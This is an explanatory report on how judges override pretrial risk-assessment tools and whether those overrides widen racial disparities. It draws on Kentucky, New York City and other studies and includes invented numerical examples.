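Frequent feedback on misconduct would be unreliable because each judge releases too few people in a short period. A judge with the mid-Atlantic city's average caseload hears about 90 cases in six months and releases about 75 people. Her misconduct rate for that period has a margin of error of about 8 points, so she could easily be praised or warned because of chance. The feedback should also use the same-release-rate comparison, so that she can't improve her figures just by jailing more people.

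Existing report cards can't identify judges whose overrides are accurate, because they measure other things. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *Harris County Felony Pretrial Detention Report* (2025) ranks judges on the share of their jailed defendants who are there because they can't afford bail, and on racial gaps in that share. A judge who has released almost everyone could score badly on the first measure, because if only two of her defendants are in jail and one can't pay, her share is 50%. The ranking may still be a useful check on money bail.

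Publishing each judge's failure rate could also make judges more cautious without making them more accurate. An approaching vote seemed to have that effect in the election study by Angelova and colleagues, and published rates might have it all year round.

### Written reasons, approval and limits by case type

The evidence on rules for overrides is mostly indirect. Requiring written reasons makes overriding more work, which would filter out bad overrides if judges with poor information were less willing to do that work. But the low-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the high-skill ones, so they don't seem to have been less confident. In Kentucky, judges had to give a brief spoken reason for an override, and the typical judge still overrode most recommendations.

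Written reasons may be more useful as data. If judges recorded why they departed from the tool, a court could check whether the facts they cited predict misconduct among people whom other judges released. It could then tell its judges, for example, that people with out-of-state addresses are not especially likely to commit misconduct.

The mid-Atlantic city requires supervisor approval only for overrides that pretrial officers recommend, and officers recommended them in about 8% of cases. Judges took these recommendations seriously. Both groups were more than 20 percentage points less likely to release someone when an officer had recommended an override. Nearly all of the recommendations favoured detention, so requiring approval evidently didn't balance harsh and lenient recommendations, perhaps because supervisors fear blame too.

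Pittsburgh quickly reviews bail set for people whom the tool recommended releasing, which is closer to an approval rule for judges. Such a review can correct a harsh override within days while leaving the first decision to the judge. But the experiment there tested the effect of having defenders at the first hearing, so it can't show whether the review improves accuracy.

To limit overrides by case type, a court would need to know where judges do well. The mid-Atlantic results don't identify any such cases, since most judges did worse than the tool in every group of defendants the researchers tried. The evidence for limits based on risk is somewhat better. Rambachan's calculations for New York supported using a statistical rule for people at very high or very low risk, but he based them on past cases, not on a trial in which judges lost discretion.

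Courts can also try to reduce overrides in general. The behavioural science organisation ideas42 (2021) argues that redesigning New York City's assessment report can make judges use its recommendation more often and so reduce detention. This might help a court whose judges mostly override badly, but it would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

### Putting the judges' information into the tool

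Judges might have less reason to override a tool that includes more of what they care about. *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, by Ursino, Hamilton and Kigirl, describes an attempt to build one in King County, Washington. Hamilton's research centre worked with local officials on a tool that covers employment, education, social support and other circumstances as well as criminal history, and scores men and women separately.

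Judges were not allowed to consider the tool's results during the pilot, so the pilot didn't test whether they would override it less. Using 28,147 pilot cases, the developers compared the tool with judges' decisions and with three common tools, including the PSA. They report that it separated low-risk from high-risk people better than the other tools, and that following it would have led to more releases with fewer missed court dates and new arrests. The second claim is harder to verify because there is no record of what detained people would have done if released.

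In the mid-Atlantic results, adding coded facts from the report to the model explained almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. If their good overrides depend on details that are hard to record on a form, a longer checklist may improve the tool without capturing what those judges know.

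## Do overrides widen racial disparities?

Overrides can widen a racial gap even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, and something close to this happened in Kentucky. After the 2011 law recommended release without money bail for most defendants, judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often than other judges, and a racial gap emerged statewide. The RAND study also found smaller racial disparities in detention where judges followed their tool more often. But following a tool doesn't remove disparities, because risk scores depend on criminal records, which differ by race partly because of differences in policing.

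### Three measures of disparity

The raw gap is the difference between the release rates of all white and all Black defendants. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because the two groups may face different charges and have different criminal records.

The same-score gap compares white and Black defendants only when they have the same risk score. It shows whether judges override the tool more often for one group. We can't use it to tell whether the tool is fairer than the judges, because a tool that gives the same recommendation to everyone with the same score has a gap of zero, however biased its scores are.

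The same-risk gap compares white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Researchers can calculate it for both judges and tools, but only by estimating what detained people would have done.

### The same-risk gap in New York City

Arnold and colleagues developed a way to estimate the same-risk gap and applied it to New York City. The usual approach, comparing defendants with similar charges and records, misses real differences in risk that the records don't capture. It can also hide discrimination that works through the charges and records themselves. For example, if a judge is especially harsh on a drug charge that police bring mostly against Black people, comparing only people with that charge will make her look even-handed.

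Their method starts with the true failure rate for each race, meaning the share who would miss court or be arrested again if judges released everyone. They estimate it by extending the trend across judges to a 100% release rate, separately for white and Black defendants. The rest is arithmetic, as this invented court shows:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 800 | 725 |
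| Released and failed | 120 | 165 |
| Would fail if all were released (estimated) | 200 | 300 |
| Release rate among those who would fail | 60% | 55% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 85% | 80% |

The first three rows come from court records and the fourth from the trend. Since 200 white defendants would fail and 120 of them were among those released, the judges released 60% of the white defendants who would fail. The same-risk gap is then

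$$\Delta = \mu\,(F_w - F_b) + (1-\mu)\,(G_w - G_b)$$

Here $F_w$ and $F_b$ are the release rates of white and Black defendants who would fail, $G_w$ and $G_b$ are the rates for those who would not, and $\mu$ is the overall failure rate, which is 25% in this court. $F_w - F_b$ and $G_w - G_b$ are both 5 points, so the same-risk gap is also 5 points. The raw gap is 7.5 points. It is 2.5 points larger because a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants in this example would fail.

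In New York City, Arnold and colleagues found that about two thirds of the raw gap likewise remained when they compared defendants with the same risk. They found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

The result depends heavily on the estimated failure rates. If 350 rather than 300 of the Black defendants in the invented court would fail, the same-risk gap drops from 5 points to 2.7.

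Judges detained some of the people a tool would release, so to apply the method to a tool, the researchers must also estimate, for each race, how many of the people it recommends releasing would fail. They again use differences between judges. They found that a machine-learning model recommended release significantly more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, although its training data did not include race.

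New York's judges weren't overriding this model, so the study doesn't measure the effect of overrides. It shows that both judges and tools can have a same-risk gap. To show that overrides make decisions less fair, a researcher would have to show that the judges' gap is larger than it would be if they followed the tool.

Another test compares the riskiest white and Black defendants whom judges release. If a judge uses the same cut-off for everyone, these two groups should be equally likely to be rearrested. In a draft of Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, which uses records from Miami and Philadelphia, such white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than such Black defendants. The judges therefore seem to have required Black defendants to be much safer before releasing them. The estimate relies on the older assumption that judges rank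 defendants in much the same way, and it covers bail decisions in general, not overrides of a tool.

### Kentucky before and after the recommendation

The most detailed evidence on overrides and race comes from Kentucky. Albright reports it in the March 2024 version of her paper on the state's bail law. (The Albright version from April 2025 has no section on race.) The table shows the share of all defendants who received lenient bail, meaning no money bail:

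| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 31.2% | 29.8% | 1.4 points |
| After it, in practice | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |
| After it, if judges had always followed it | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |

After the change, lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common for white defendants but only about 7 points more common for Black defendants.

The last row assumes that everyone at high risk would have received money bail. It shows a racial gap because Black defendants had higher risk scores, averaging 6.4 against 5.3 for white defendants. Most of that difference came from past missed court dates, felony convictions and violent convictions. Following every recommendation would therefore have slightly widened the original gap, but far less than the judges' actual decisions did.

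If about 15% of high-risk defendants received lenient bail, these figures suggest that judges overrode the recommendation and set money bail for roughly 61% of the Black defendants and 52% of the white defendants it covered.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright repeated her comparison with high-risk defendants separately for each race. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Her direct estimate of the difference was 8.0 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the effect probably did differ by race, but the difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points.

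Differences in risk scores can't explain the disparity. After the law took effect, among defendants with scores low enough for the recommendation to apply, white defendants were consistently more likely to receive lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score. At higher scores, the two groups fared about the same. Before the law, their rates of lenient bail overlapped at most scores, and at a few scores Black defendants were more likely to receive it.

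This timing weakens the case that overrides are useful corrections. Judges also heard police reports before June 2011, but they had not been setting money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. Black defendants might have been riskier than white defendants with the same scores, and judges might have known this from the reports. However, such private information can explain the new gap only if judges began to act on it when they started receiving the recommendation.

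### How a gap can open without unequal treatment in any court

Most of the Kentucky gap seems to come from differences between courts. An invented state with two counties shows how this works. County A has 80% of the state's white defendants and 40% of its Black defendants, and the rest are in County B. At first, judges in both counties release 60% of defendants, whatever their race. The state then introduces a recommendation to release more people. Judges in County A follow it more often than judges in County B, who go on deciding as before:

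| | Release rate before | Release rate after |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 60% | 80% |
| County B | 60% | 60% |
| White defendants statewide | 60% | 76% |
| Black defendants statewide | 60% | 68% |

Statewide release rates for white and Black defendants now differ by 8 percentage points, although each county still releases both groups at the same rate. If risk scores are similar across counties, the gap also appears among defendants with the same score. A researcher with only statewide data could easily conclude that judges were overriding the recommendation because of defendants' race.

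To test for this in Kentucky, Albright let the response to the recommendation vary by judge in her statistical model. The 8-point difference between white and Black defendants then shrank by 75%, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. She got similar results when she let the response vary by county instead. Some unequal treatment by individual judges is still possible, since the difference did not disappear entirely.

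The share of defendants who are Black varies widely across Kentucky, so differences between courts can easily produce a racial gap. In more than half of the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Among 113 judges with enough cases to compare, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher increased lenient bail by 4.1 points less in response to the recommendation. At that rate, a judge whose defendants were 35% Black would have increased lenient bail by about 12 points less than a judge whose defendants were 5% Black, a large difference given that the average increase was 15 points.

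Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law found the same pattern in releases. According to Albright, Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law. Once she accounted for circuit courts changing differently over time, the change in racial disparities disappeared.

It is less clear why judges in these counties responded differently. Albright had data on county population and crime, and on 94 judges' race, gender, years of experience, whether they had faced an opponent in the last election, and how often the people they released had missed court or been rearrested. The relationship between the share of Black defendants and the judge's response remained after she accounted for these factors, but it was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural. Judges in Kentucky's cities may simply have worked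 differently from judges in its small towns.

Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political protection in racially mixed counties. She cites research that found punishment in Southern state courts was harshest where about 40% of defendants were Black. Her suggestion would fit the view that judges override recommendations because they fear blame, but she did not directly measure how much protection judges thought they had.

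Whatever the judges' motives, a Black defendant in a county where judges ignored the recommendation faced money bail more often than a white defendant with the same score elsewhere. But the cause matters to a court trying to close the gap. In the invented state, training each judge to treat defendants equally wouldn't narrow the gap, because every judge already does. Getting County B's judges to follow the recommendation as often as County A's would close it completely.

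### Moderate-risk defendants before the same judge

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019), an earlier version of the Kentucky research, had a more troubling result. It examined 383,080 first bail decisions for male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants, and differences in charges and criminal records explained little of the change in racial disparity after the law. For low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of the change. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap that had not existed before the law appeared even between Black and white men whose cases the same judge decided in the same month.

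Albright offers an explanation that doesn't require hostility towards Black defendants. Kentucky's judges heard only the risk level, and "moderate" covered every score from 6 to 13. A judge who knew that Black defendants tended to have longer records might have guessed that a moderate-risk Black man was close to 13 and a moderate-risk white man close to 6. This would still be racial discrimination, because the judge would be treating two men with the same score differently based on race. If judges were guessing in this way, officers could reduce the discrimination by telling them the exact score.

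The 2024 results are more reliable. The state changed the checklist in March 2011, partway through the earlier study's period, so "moderate" didn't mean quite the same thing before and after. The later analysis begins after that change, leaves out the offences affected by the law's citation rule, and includes women. But it combines low- and moderate-risk defendants when testing for differences between judges, which could hide a gap that exists only at moderate risk. The 2019 evidence of unequal treatment by the same judge is still only suggestive, which is how Albright herself described it.

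People also disagree about what to blame for the Kentucky gap. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, cites the moderate-risk result as evidence that risk assessment harms Black defendants. The gap did come after the law, and a legislature that adopts a tool should expect judges to override it. But everyone with a low or moderate score got the same recommendation, and the gap would have been about a third as large if judges had always followed that recommendation. The harm arose because the law introduced a recommendation that judges could ignore, and some judges ignored it much more than others.

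### Judges who follow the tool more often

Comparisons between judges suggest that following a tool can reduce disparities. In the RAND study, Anwar and colleagues found that racial disparities in pretrial detention declined as judges followed the tool's recommendations more often.

Part of this may come from releasing more people. A judge who releases nearly everyone can't have a large percentage-point gap in detention rates, whatever her attitude to race, and the judges who most often followed the tool released far more people than the others. The comparison also depends on whether disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a strict judge detains 70% of white and 80% of Black defendants, and a lenient one detains 20% and 27%, the lenient judge has the smaller gap, 7 points against 10. But her Black defendants are 35% more likely than her white defendants to be detained, compared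 with 14% more likely for the strict judge.

The gap in percentage points is usually the more useful of the two measures for defendants, since it shows how many more people stay in jail out of every 100 Black defendants than out of every 100 white defendants. By that measure, a judge who moves from strict to lenient reduces the disparity even if her view of Black defendants doesn't change.

The RAND and Kentucky results are compatible, even though judges in Kentucky also became more lenient on average and the gap there grew. Kentucky started with almost no gap, since about 30% of both white and Black defendants received lenient bail, and then some judges changed much more than others. In the invented state, the gap grows from zero to 8 points when only County A changes, and returns to zero if County B catches up. A court system that adopts a tool could therefore see disparities rise at first,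 then fall if the slower judges follow.

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that the 10% of judges whose overrides were more accurate than the tool were also fairer than the tool. Accuracy and fairness could easily go together, because a judge who detains a low-risk Black man and releases a higher-risk white man in his place adds to both the racial gap and the number of missed court dates or new arrests. This explanation would fit the survey in which the city's less skilled judges reported giving more weight to race. But the fairer group is only about six judges, too few for a firm conclusion about why they were fairer.

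The finding shows that overrides do not always widen disparities. But it gives little support for letting all judges override, because a court would have trouble identifying these six judges, and the other judges' overrides made decisions less accurate for both Black and white defendants.

In the Wisconsin trial, Imai and colleagues found that giving the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. This adds little evidence on whether overrides widen disparities, because the PSA changed the judge's decisions so little overall that it could hardly have widened or narrowed a racial gap much.

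### Bias in the arrest record

The main objection to reducing overrides is that the tools may be biased. Suppose 40% of the young men in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police arrest half the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so they arrest 20% of the young men in the first and 10% in the second. A tool built on those arrests will rate men from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though they are no more likely to offend.

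Testing the tool won't reveal the problem if the test also counts arrests, because more men from the first neighbourhood will be arrested again, just as the tool predicted. The same-risk gap has this weakness too, because it counts a new arrest as real misconduct. Missed court dates depend less on where police patrol, but they can reflect who has a car or a boss who allows time off.

Even with perfect arrest data, a tool can make more mistakes about one group while its scores mean the same thing for both. In this invented example, 40% of people labelled high risk and 10% of people labelled low risk are arrested again, whatever their race:

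| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 400 | 200 |
| High risk, but not arrested again | 240 | 120 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 780 | 840 |
| Share of those not arrested again who were labelled high risk | 31% | 14% |

Among defendants who would stay out of trouble, Black defendants are more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk. This is because Black defendants, including those who would stay out of trouble, more often have the characteristics the tool uses to predict risk, not because the tool scores anyone incorrectly.

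*Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), a Center for Court Innovation report, found a similar pattern with real defendants when it applied a research tool to New York City cases. The tool's overall accuracy was similar across racial and ethnic groups, but it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants high risk than white or Hispanic defendants. Similar overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate of harmful errors for Black defendants. The tool was not the PSA and no court used it, so the result doesn't show how large the difference would be with the PSA.

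People who want fewer overrides reply that the alternative to a biased tool is a judge, who may be more biased. Judges see the same arrest records, and those in the RAND study often penalised criminal history more heavily than the tool did. If past policing has made Black defendants' records longer, these overrides worsen the effect of that policing. A judge could instead discount a record because she thinks police make too many weak arrests in a neighbourhood, which might narrow the gap. But the judges in the RAND study who most often overrode release recommendations had wider disparities, so such corrections can't have been common enough to outweigh the other overrides.

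The reply is a convincing reason to compare tools with judges instead of with an ideal, but it doesn't excuse the tool's own bias, which designers can reduce. Arnold and colleagues have since developed methods for building algorithms that correct for differences in the recorded facts between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. These methods still measure misconduct by new arrests and missed court dates, so they can't remove bias in the arrests themselves.

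The cut-off for release also affects how much of the racial disparity in a tool's ratings carries over into bail decisions. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. If judges had always followed that advice, the gap between white and Black defendants in receiving lenient bail would have been 3.3 percentage points. White defendants were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk, so if the legislature had recommended lenient bail only at low risk, judges who always followed the advice would have produced a gap of about 10 points, slightly wider than the actual gap of 9.3 points with overrides.
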